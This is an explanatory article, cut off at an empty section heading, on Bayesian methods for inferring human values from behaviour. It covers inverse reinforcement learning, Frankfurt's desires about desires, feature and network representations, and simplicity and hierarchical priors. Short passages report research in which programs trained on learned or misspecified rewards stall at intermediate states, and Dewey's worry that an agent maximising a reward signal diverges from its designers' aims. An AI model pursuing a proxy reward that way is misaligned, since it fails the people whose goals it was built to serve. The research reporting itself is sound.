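# Bayesian inference of human values: priors over value systems and over which values people endorse

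## Treating a person's values as an unknown to be inferred

Bayesian inference of human values is a method for learning what a person cares about from evidence, mainly from what the person does. The learner, which may be an economist, a psychologist or a computer program, assigns a probability to each of a set of candidate value systems and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. A value system consists of everything a person values, the weight of each value, and the person's attitudes to those values. The attitudes matter because people often act on desires they reject. A smoker can crave cigarettes and also want to be rid of the craving, and a learner that records only the craving misses the smoker's wish to lose it.

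The method draws on two bodies of work that developed separately. Economists and computer scientists worked out how to estimate preferences from choices, while philosophers asked what it means for someone to approve or disapprove of their own desires.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. Its handiest form compares two hypotheses by their odds, which are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

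posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) describes a person who shows a robot, once, how to place a vase at the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, may be content with it anywhere on the table, or may want it above a cup. Invented numbers can show how Bayes' rule applies to the first two possibilities. Suppose the table has ten places for a vase, and the robot starts with odds of 1 to 3 for "centre" against "anywhere". A person who wants the centre chooses it nine times in ten, and a person who is content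 with any place chooses it one time in ten, so the likelihood ratio is 9. After the demonstration, the odds are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75% if these are the only two candidates. A second placement in the centre multiplies the odds by 9 again, to 27 to 1, provided the two placements are independent given what the person wants.

If the centre of the table is also the spot above the cup, a person who wants the vase above the cup will choose the centre just as often as a person who wants it in the centre. The likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is 1, so repeated choices at the same table won't change the odds, however many there are, but a choice made after the cup is moved might.

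With so little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) point out in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of Bayesian methods for learning to act, that a prior stops a few data points from pulling an estimate far from the truth. This works only if the prior is reasonable.

### From behaviour back to a reward function

"She wants it in the centre" is too loose a hypothesis for most purposes, because a learner has to work out how probable each action would be if the hypothesis were true. Researchers therefore usually write each hypothesis as a reward function, a rule that represents what an agent values by giving a number to each state or action. They describe the person's behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, or the probability of each action.

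To get from one to the other, the learner also needs a model of the surroundings. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A person who passes through the states s0, s1, s2 and so on collects

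R(s0) + γ R(s1) + γ² R(s2) + …

where R is the reward function. An optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as it can be from every starting state.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of the three needed the entire policy as input, which nobody has for a real person.

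Economists had developed a similar approach earlier. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the economic work through Daniel McFadden's research in 1973 and Rust's own in 1987, and shows that economics and inverse reinforcement learning have arrived at closely related mathematics.

Inferring a reward function is more useful than copying behaviour when the situation changes. A list of the routes a driver took last year is of little help in a city the driver has never visited, but a reward function that trades off time against hills and scenery still applies. Rawat and Rust describe a very large example, in which researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Their economic example is Denmark, which has taxed new cars heavily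 for so long that economists can learn little from past variation about what a tax cut would do. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to compute how people would respond to tax rates the country had not tried.

Several reward functions can make the same policy optimal, as with the vase and the cup, so these successes do not show that anyone has found the true one. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed for this reason.

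### Noisily rational choice

People also make mistakes. If a learner assumed that a person always takes the best available action, a single mistake would make it assign probability zero to the person's actual reward function, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise that probability.

The usual remedy is to treat the person as noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational): better options are more probable, but no option is impossible. Brown and colleagues write the formula out in full. In slightly different notation, the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in state s is

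P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a, R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q(s, b, R))

Here Q(s, a, R) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b and makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter α sets how reliably the person picks good actions. At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and when α is large the person almost always chooses the best action.

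Dividing the formula for action a by the formula for action b gives the odds of choosing a over b as exp(α × the difference in their Q-values). If two options differ by one unit, α = 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, so the person picks the better option 73% of the time. At α = 3, the odds are about 20 to 1, and the person picks the better option 95% of the time. "Errors" become less frequent as the difference in value grows, which is at least roughly how people seem to choose.

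Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In Rawat and Rust's account, the person always chooses the best option, and the choices look random because the observer sees only part of what the person sees. A commuter who takes the slow road may have made a mistake, or may be collecting a parcel. The two interpretations can give identical probabilities, but to infer what the commuter values, it matters a good deal whether the slow road was a mistake or a choice made for a reason the observer can't see.

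### A probability for every candidate

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put these pieces together. Earlier methods had looked for a single reward function, and Ramachandran and Amir argued that typical evidence is too thin for that. Their illustration has four states. The person keeps returning to one of them, s1, from which the chosen action leads back to s1 with probability 0.4 and on to s2 or s3 with probability 0.3 each. Perhaps the person prizes s1 itself. But a person who prizes s2 also has reason to keep going back to s1, and so does one who prizes s3. Picking one of these and discarding the others would throw away what the learner knows about its own ignorance, so Ramachandran and Amir kept a probability for each:

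P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, and the term before it is the likelihood, which the noisily rational formula supplies. To turn the products into probabilities, a learner must divide each by their total over all reward functions, and that total is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoided computing it with a sampling method that needs only the ratio between two candidates, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

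They assumed that the person is trying to maximise total reward and is not, say, trying things out to see what happens. They also assumed that the person's policy stays the same over time, which lets the learner multiply the probabilities of separate actions. Neither assumption is safe for human beings over a span of years. Researchers have since built models of uncertain and fallible people, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that the ones it reviews still hold the person's policy fixed.

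Daniel Dewey came to a similar idea from a different worry. Dewey's concern was the design of very capable artificial agents, and Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued against building such an agent to maximise a reward signal, on the ground that the signal can come apart from what its designers want. LessWrong's *Value Learning*, an encyclopedia entry on an internet forum about reasoning and AI, quotes the alternative: the designers give the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability distribution over them. A utility function here gives a number to a whole history of the agent's dealings with the world. The agent rates a history h by averaging over the pool:

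expected value of h = Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The probabilities depend on the history, so what the agent observes changes what it pursues. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) describes this step as extending ordinary machine learning from facts about the world to moral facts.

Dewey's formula is far more general than Ramachandran and Amir's, but it leaves open which utility functions belong in the pool, how probable each should be at the start, and why a given observation should favour one over another. Four years earlier, Ramachandran and Amir had answered all three questions for the much narrower case of a person with one fixed reward function who acts on it with some noise.

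### Desires about desires

A single fixed reward function has no obvious way to represent a smoker who wants not to want cigarettes. The classic treatment of such people is Frankfurt (1971), *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Frankfurt called a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have a certain first-order desire a second-order desire. He used "will" to mean the desire that actually moves a person to act. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will, and not just to feel it, has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition.

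Frankfurt's best-known example is three drug addicts whose addictions have the same physical basis and are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and wants to act on the second desire but never does. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but has no preference about which one to act on. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade.

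The addicts in Frankfurt's example all take the drug. An observer who recorded only that could not tell them apart, and a reward function fitted to the record would assign the drug a high reward in every case. Observing more of their behavior might help, because the unwilling addict tries everything to get free and the willing one does not. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not statistical inference, but his example shows that candidate value systems would have to include a person's desires and, separately, the person's stance towards those desires.

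A person's stance toward their desires doesn't reliably show which desires they have, either. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and, to understand them better, wants to feel a craving for the drug. The physician may have no desire to take it. In that case, a learner that inferred a craving from this wish would be wrong.

Philosophers disagree about what the stance is. For Frankfurt it is a further preference, which may be capricious and need not be a moral judgement. Watson (1975), responding to the same problem in *Free Agency*, distinguishes wanting something from valuing it, which means thinking it good. This distinction matters for inferring values from behaviour. If the strength of a desire is just its power to produce action, then a person's strongest desire need not be for what they value most, and a learner can measure the strength of a person's desires without measuring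 what the person values.

The vocabulary for the Bayesian version is broader than either philosopher's. A craving counts as one of a person's values, even if the person disowns it, because it influences what they do. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Endorsement is a person's approval (positive) or disapproval (negative) of one of their values from the standpoint of another. Frankfurt (2005), in later lectures, similarly describes people as approving or disapproving of what they notice themselves feeling. Endorsement adds degrees, because a person can mildly regret one habit and loathe another. A person's endorsement structure is the full set of these approvals and disapprovals, with their strengths.

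### Ana and the bacon

Ana is a hypothetical person who eats bacon most mornings but says she wishes she didn't. Nothing suggests that she has an addiction like the one in Frankfurt's example, and some mornings she eats something else.

The obvious guess is that Ana values the taste of bacon, but she may care more about a quick breakfast or about eating what the rest of the household eats. Her remark suggests that she also values something that counts against eating bacon, perhaps her health or the welfare of pigs. She may well hold several of these values at once, and each can carry more or less weight.

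Her words "I wish I didn't" don't settle which of her values she endorses. If she cares about animals, she may disapprove of her taste for bacon, which would make her a milder case of the unwilling addict. Or she may be comfortable with liking bacon and wish only that it were better for her, in which case she regrets a fact about bacon and doesn't disown any of her values.

Her breakfasts are evidence that something about bacon motivates her, though they may show little about whether she approves of that motivation. Her remark seems to be better evidence of her attitude. But speaking is behaviour too, and people have various motives for it. A woman entirely happy with her breakfast might say the same thing to be polite to a vegetarian guest.

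## How a candidate value system is written down

How a learner writes down candidate value systems determines which ones it can consider and how much it has to learn. Researchers have used tables of rewards, weighted sums of features, and networks in which a person holds some values for the sake of others.

### Tables and weighted sums

The least restrictive reward function is a table with one number for every action in every state. Suppose that each morning Ana is rushed or not, and eats alone or with her household, which makes four states. In each state she can have bacon, porridge or toast, so her table has 4 × 3 = 12 entries.

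Even if the learner knows her behaviour perfectly, it contains too few numbers to determine all 12 rewards. In each state the probabilities of the three breakfasts add up to one, so any two of them fix the third, and her whole policy has 4 × 2 = 8 free numbers, four fewer than the rewards. If breakfast has no effect on the next morning's state, the missing information is the overall level of reward in each state. Adding 10 to the reward of all three breakfasts in one state leaves her choices unchanged, and the learner could do this separately in each of the four states.

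Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the general result for a close relative of the noisily rational rule. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and let T(s′|s, a) be the probability that this leads to state s′. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the policy π and also makes v(s) the total the person can expect from state s onwards:

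r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here γ is the discount factor, and a larger λ means more random choices. The learner can observe π but has to infer v, which has one free number per state. Ana's v has four such numbers, however many breakfasts the learner watches.

A weighted sum of features has far fewer unknowns. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward of a state as

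R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

where each φ is a feature the learner can observe, such as whether a car is in the middle lane, and each w is an unknown weight. In one of their experiments a program had to learn what was rewarding on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. A table would have needed 16,384 numbers. Abbeel and Ng divided the grid into 64 blocks and used one weight for each. A list of named values with a weight for each, such as health and loyalty, has the same form.

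Suppose the learner scores Ana's breakfasts for taste and health: bacon gets 3 and 0, porridge 1 and 2, toast 1 and 1. The learner now has two unknowns, the weights w_taste and w_health, instead of twelve. With α = 1 and breakfast still not affecting the next day, the log odds of bacon over porridge are 2w_taste − 2w_health, and those of bacon over toast are 2w_taste − w_health. If these are 1 and 1.5 in Ana's record, then w_health is 0.5 and w_taste is 1. If toast had scored 2 and 1 instead, both comparisons would have depended only on the difference between the weights, and the learner could not have found either weight. Rolland and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind and note that a smaller set of features makes the reward easier to identify.

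The drawback is that someone has to choose the features. If Ana eats bacon partly because her household does, and the learner has no feature for company, some of the influence of company will show up in the weight on taste. Abbeel and Ng show that their program does worse than the person it learns from by an amount that grows only in proportion to the part of the reward the features miss. This is more reassuring for someone building a self-driving car than for someone who wants to know what Ana values, since the program can perform well without recovering the true weights.

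### Values that serve other values

Neither form records why a person values something. De Font-Reaulx (2023), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this omission matters because people care about far more than they ever get to show. For example, De Font-Reaulx would not want a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one. A learner could perfectly match all the values a person has shown and still be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

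One way to predict what a person values is to use statistics about other people. Spotify, for example, can predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band by using data from millions of other listeners. De Font-Reaulx doubts that this will work in general, since many values depend on a person's particular circumstances, and new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe have no precedents. Yet people make such predictions successfully all the time. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health and bodily integrity, which the cousin presumably values.

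The proposal is to build this reasoning into the candidates. The value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value, r(o), which it has for its own sake, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i)

Impact(o, x) is the expected value, as far as x is concerned, if o happens, minus the expected value if o doesn't happen. For an outcome x that either occurs or fails to occur, this simplifies to

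Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, and they have to be about what o would cause, not just what tends to accompany it. If nurses get vaccinated more than other people and are also exposed to more flu, vaccinated people might catch flu more often than average, but that would be no reason to avoid the vaccine.

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and its absence 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. Then Impact(vaccinated, flu) = −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = 6. If she also mildly dislikes being vaccinated, with r = −1, then V(vaccinated) = 5. Now suppose she already has enough immunity to keep her risk at 4% with or without the vaccine. The impact is then zero, V(vaccinated) is −1, and she has no reason to get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx's formula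 separates the two cases because it subtracts the risk she would face without the vaccine, whereas the usual calculation in reinforcement learning counts only what follows a state, so it would include the same 4% risk after vaccination in both.

The learner can also use Miriam's choices to infer her values. In a second candidate, she hardly minds flu, at −10, so the impact is 0.6 and V(vaccinated) is −0.4. With α = 1, the noisily rational rule gives her about a 99% chance of getting the vaccine under the first candidate and 40% under the second, so one vaccination multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 2.5. The learner can then predict her attitude to something she has never encountered, such as a new nasal spray that she believed would cut her risk from 10% to 7%. Ignoring any dislike of sprays, it would be worth 3 to her under the first candidate and 0.3 under the second. This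 is what de Font-Reaulx means by inferring values from other values.

### How much the network adds

De Font-Reaulx attributes the neglect of this structure to utility functions, which can represent that Miriam values both vaccination and freedom from flu, but not that she values vaccination because she values freedom from flu. On this account, an inverse reinforcement learner might infer from her getting vaccinated that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself.

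A reward function might assign a value to vaccination itself, but it doesn't have to. If it assigns −100 to flu and nothing to vaccination, then together with a model of how vaccines work, it predicts that Miriam will get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx grants that reinforcement learning can do this when the learner has a model of the world.

The complaint does apply to the widely used method of learning rewards from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour, which assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) suppose instead that people also consider what they expect to happen next. They prove that if each clip shows a single step, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned "reward" is the expected future reward plus a constant, so states that only lead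 to reward are treated as rewarding in themselves.

In their three-state example, a program can reach a goal with a reward of 20 only through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and after each success it waits about 15 steps for another chance. Continuing to the goal each time gives an average reward of about 1.1 per step. A program that maximises the learned reward stays in the intermediate state forever and gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a program trained on a learned reward stopped at the top of a ladder that it had to pass on the way to a key.

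Separating means from ends is therefore worthwhile, but the network reduces the number of unknowns less than it seems to. The formula has an intrinsic value r(o) for every outcome, as many as a table has entries. There are fewer values to infer only if we assume that most are zero, which is an assumption about people and belongs in the prior. Each link also requires two beliefs, such as Miriam's estimates of her risk of flu with and without the vaccine. If the learner has to infer these from her behaviour too, it may have more unknowns than it would with a table.

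Intrinsic values are a harder case. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but who can give no further reason for hating pain. A learner can use the network to get from the exercise to the hatred of pain, but not from there to whether the man cares about tigers for their own sake, because no causal link connects the two. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes fast cars, free speech, the preservation of the tiger and Liverpool scoring. Some of these may serve deeper values, but it is difficult to see what deeper value Liverpool scoring would serve.

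The scorpion example works because nearly everyone wants to avoid injury. The confidence about Macron's cousin comes from knowing this already, and the network only extends it from injuries to scorpions. De Font-Reaulx also cites evidence from neuroscience that the brain computes expected values. This supports the idea that people derive some values from others, but it doesn't show that only a few values are underived. The claim that human values are not irreducibly complex depends on how many underived values there are, which the argument doesn't establish.

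### Values that rest on false beliefs

De Font-Reaulx ends with an unanswered question about someone who values smoking because they wrongly believe that it barely affects their health, and who would not smoke otherwise. Should an AI system help them to smoke?

Suppose smoking has an intrinsic value of 5 to a person, and serious illness has a value of −100. If they believe smoking raises their risk of illness by one percentage point, V(smoking) is 5 − 1 = 4. If the true figure were 20 points, the same intrinsic values would give 5 − 20 = −15.

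To compute both numbers, a learner has to separate what the person wants from what the person believes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumed the person's beliefs were correct would infer that the left edge had something good. They estimate the rewards and the person's expectations as two separate functions, and prove that the estimated rewards match what the person wants even when the expectations are wrong. The proof assumes that some reward function can express what the person wants and that the person ranks clips by how they imagine the future will continue.

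So a learner might know both the 4 and the −15, but which one it should act on is not a statistical question. Acting on the 4 helps the smoker towards an outcome they would reject if they knew the facts, while acting on the −15 overrides their wishes because of the learner's view of the facts. Telling the smoker about the risk looks better than either. In other cases, it is less clear what someone would want if their beliefs changed. A man may keep a promise to a dead friend partly because he believes that the friend somehow knows. Without that belief he might or might not keep the promise, and he may never have separated the belief from his other reasons for keeping it.

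### The objection to preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the problem starts earlier, with the decision to represent values as preferences or utilities at all. One of their objections is that a reward function adds up separate numbers for separate moments, so it can't easily express the wish to keep a promise unless each state includes a record of what the person promised.

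A utility function ranks any two options or gives them equal value, but a person's preferences may have gaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a small bonus for moving would make them prefer to move, but it may well not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people do have such gaps.

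Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deepest objection to preference rankings is that people construct their preferences, often on the spot, from reasons and concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, and a ranking leaves out those reasons. Treating each concept as a weighted feature helps only a little, because applying a concept can take a lot of reasoning. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it. They propose instead to model a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options under several concepts, combines the evaluations as far as they can, and then acts on a ranking that may be incomplete.

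In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that a preference ordering can't easily represent why someone values something, such as honesty because it enables trust, or family as part of a flourishing life. De Font-Reaulx's network can represent the honesty example, since honesty helps to cause trust. The family example doesn't fit, because family life is part of a flourishing life and not a cause that makes it more probable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging.

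### A larger set of candidates

A Bayesian can accept much of this. Bayes' rule requires only that each candidate, together with a choice model, gives a probability to each behaviour. A ranking with gaps can do that, so the candidates don't have to be utility functions.

*A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to put a prior on such rankings. Each item has a position on several scales and ranks above another only if it is higher on all of them. A single scale puts every pair in order, but with two, such as freedom and security, the democracy can be higher on the first and the secure country on the second, so that neither ranks above the other. The paper applies the method to witness lists of bishops and logs of software agents rather than to anyone's values, but the mathematics is the same.

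In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) learn two utility functions at once from a person's choices. They prove that a person who has to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a learner that assumes a complete ranking, because the person may choose one option today and the other tomorrow, which the learner would treat as an error. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) instead puts reward functions in a strict order of priority, where a lower-ranked one counts only when the higher ones tie.

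Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a learner could use Bayesian methods to invert their staged model, but they doubt that decisions alone provide enough information. They suggest drawing on what language models have learned about the meaning of words like "helpful".

Larger sets of candidates take more computation to search. Four options have 24 complete rankings, but 219 rankings if some pairs can be left unranked. For six options, the figures are 720 and 130,023. Li and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing comparisons with smooth approximations because an exact search slows sharply as the lists grow.

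Allowing any utility function over whole histories also creates a problem that more computing power won't solve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One candidate is that the person likes apples more than oranges. Another is that they want exactly this sequence of purchases and nothing else, which explains the record perfectly but is useless for predicting anything new.

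Candidates drawn from a very flexible set may also have no part that represents values. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write short programs that might reproduce a person's behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to assign each one a probability. Each program mixes habits, conventions and aims together. A program could predict every one of Ana's breakfasts and still contain nothing that represents her concern for taste or for pigs.

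Enlarging the set is also likely to add more pairs of candidates like the vase in the centre and the vase above the cup, which no number of choices at the same table could distinguish.

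## Where the prior probabilities come from

A learner has to give each candidate value system a probability before it sees what Ana eats, and that choice can decide what it concludes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people care about the welfare of pigs, that those who care eat bacon on a given morning with probability 0.2, and that those who don't care eat it with probability 0.6. A learner that uses the 80% as its prior starts with odds of 4 to 1 that Ana cares. When she eats bacon, it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.2/0.6 or 1/3, and gets 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57, so it concludes that she probably cares. A learner that starts from even odds gets 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, and concludes that she probably doesn't.

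The two learners' probabilities converge as they see more breakfasts. After three mornings of bacon, the probabilities are 0.13 and 0.04. But the odds between candidates that predict the same behaviour, like the vase in the centre and the vase above the cup, stay at the prior odds.

*Preference Construction* (2025), which presents a method for learning preferences from people's comparisons of options, adopts an even prior "for simplicity". An even prior is less neutral than it looks, because the probabilities it assigns depend on how the learner lists the candidates. With two candidates, "cares about pigs" and "doesn't care", each gets 1/2. If the learner splits the first into "cares about pigs alone" and "cares about all farm animals", each of the three candidates gets 1/3. The probability that Ana cares about pigs then rises to 2/3, although the learner has found out nothing new about her.

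### Simplicity

A simplicity prior favours candidates with short descriptions. The learner writes each candidate in a fixed language as a string of bits, and gives a candidate of length L a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L). Each extra bit halves the probability, so a candidate whose description is 10 bits shorter is 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable. In the most general version, L is the candidate's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Duersch and Catanach (2021) use this idea in *Parsimonious Inference* to put a prior on machine-learning models of any design, as a formal version of Occam's razor.

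A simplicity prior can help explain the choices of a shopper who bought ten apples and then two oranges. One hypothesis is that the shopper prefers apples and picks one five times in six, which gives this sequence a probability of (5/6)^10 × (1/6)^2, or about 0.0045. The other is that the shopper wanted exactly this sequence, which gives it a probability of 1. If the second hypothesis is longer only because it must list the twelve purchases at one bit each, the prior favours the first by 2^12, or 4,096, to 1. The posterior odds are then about 18 to 1 in favour of the preference for apples.

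However, the result depends on the language. In a language with a shorthand for runs, "ten apples, two oranges" might take only 6 bits. The prior would then favour the liking for apples by just 64 to 1, and the posterior odds would be about 3.5 to 1 for the useless candidate. Description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, but a 1,000-bit translator still allows prior probabilities to differ by a factor of 2^1000. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a post on LessWrong, argues that nobody can put a meaningful bound on the probability of a given event under such a prior without further assumptions, such as a choice of language.

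The prior also rests on the empirical assumption that people's values are simple in the chosen language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes.

### Other people

A learner that has observed other people can base its prior over Ana's values on what it learned about theirs. In a hierarchical model, each person's values are a draw from a group distribution, and the learner infers that distribution and the individuals' values at the same time.

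Take the weight Ana puts on taste. Suppose that in her group this weight has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. Her breakfasts, taken alone, suggest a weight of 5, but with so few of them the estimate has an error variance of 4. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate is an average of the two figures:

(1 × 5 + 4 × 2) / (1 + 4) = 2.6

Each figure's weight is proportional to the other's variance, so the less reliable her record, the closer the estimate is to the group's mean. With sixteen times as many breakfasts, the error variance would fall to 0.25 and the estimate would rise to 4.4. Statisticians call this pull towards the mean shrinkage. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) notes that shrinkage is equivalent to penalising an estimate for its distance from the group's mean.

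Other people's preferences can also show which preferences go together. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns these connections from people whose full preferences are on record, so a new user's answer to one question also changes its predictions for questions it hasn't asked.

The learner also has to estimate the group's distribution, and a poor estimate can make its predictions worse. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) tests this on a survey in which each person made 16 choices among digital cameras. When the learner saw only a few choices per person, a broad prior fixed in advance predicted best. The prior learned from the other respondents helped only once there was enough information about each person to determine how strongly to pull individual estimates toward the group average.

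### Learning whose welfare counts

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) apply a hierarchical model to moral values. They ask how children learn to trade off different people's interests from only scattered examples of what adults do.

They start from a person who cares only about their own welfare, R, and then let that person take other people's welfare into account. In slightly different notation, person i's utility is

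U_i = (1 − g_i) R_i + g_i Σ_j a_ij R_j

Here g_i, between 0 and 1, is how much person i cares about others, and a_ij is the weight person i gives to person j. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call this a recursive utility calculus because one person's utility contains other people's. When the step is repeated, person i also cares about the people their friends care about.

A child could not learn a separate a_ij for everybody. A society of 20 people already has 380 of them, and none would help with a stranger. The model therefore derives them from six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards particular people who cooperate with you) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). The weight on person j is the sum of the weights on every principle that covers j, plus a term b_ij for any personal attachment:

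a_ij = b_ij + Σ_p w_ip f_p(i, j)

The function f_p is 1 if principle p covers the pair and 0 if not, and g_i is 1 minus the weight on self.

Suppose Rosa puts a weight of 0.5 on self, 0.3 on kin and 0.2 on all people. Her brother then gets a weight of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 and a stranger gets 0.2. She can give up 4 units of welfare to give someone else 10. Helping her brother changes her utility by −0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5, and helping the stranger changes it by −2 + 1 = −1. Under the noisily rational rule with α = 1, she helps her brother 62% of the time and the stranger 27% of the time. A child who watches Rosa can infer her weights from whom she helps.

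In the hierarchical part of the model, each person's weights are drawn from a normal distribution around their group's average, then rescaled to be positive and sum to one. The child infers the group averages along with the individuals' weights. When a new member of a group appears, the child can start from that group's average.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this in a simulated society of 20 people in two equal groups. The simulated child saw up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by relatives and members of its own group. It quickly learned their weights but remained very unsure about the other group. It also had to work out who had reciprocal ties with whom. It soon identified the members of the wider cooperative community but was slower and less accurate at identifying ties between particular pairs.

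To get from what the child knows about other people's values to the child's own values, the model adds two meta-preferences, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call "meta-values". Under one of these, external alignment, the child tries to match the weights of the people it values. The best match is an average of their weights in which each person counts in proportion to how much the child values them, so a child with a strong attachment to one caregiver ends up with nearly that caregiver's weights.

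Under internal alignment, the child tries to make its principles fit its feelings about particular people. Suppose a girl gives each of ten outsiders a weight of 0.1, all of it from the principle of valuing all people. She then becomes fond of one of them, with an attachment of 1, so she values him at 1.1 while her principles still assign him 0.1. In the model, she minimises the sum of the squared gaps between feeling and principle by raising her weight on all people to 0.2, the average of her feelings for the ten, and lowering her weight on her own group by 0.1, which keeps the total weight on each of its members the same. Repeating the process from the new weights raises the weight on all people further. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare this with Huckleberry Finn, whose bond with Jim, an escaped slave, conflicts with the values he grew up with.

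They then ran the model over many generations, starting with people who cared mainly about their kin and in-group. In each generation, some people formed an attachment to a randomly chosen person other than their caregiver. When 5% did so, values hardly changed. At 15%, the society shifted completely to impartial values, but only after many generations. At 25%, impartial values predominated after three generations. When people formed attachments mostly to those they already met often, this took about ten generations even at 25%. Without internal alignment, values changed little or not at all, whatever the percentage. New attachments within the group did not make an impartial society parochial again. In separate simulations of individuals, however, hatred of one person could narrow the hater's values.

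These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from observations of children. The model also gives everyone the same two meta-values, and it reduces a person's welfare to a single number, so it can't represent a conflict between Ana's liking for bacon and her concern for her health. A prior can still use the model's more general idea that people take their values from those they love. If that is true, a person's family and friends are evidence about that person's values, and a close friend outside the group is a reason to expect those values to change.

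### Evolution and psychology

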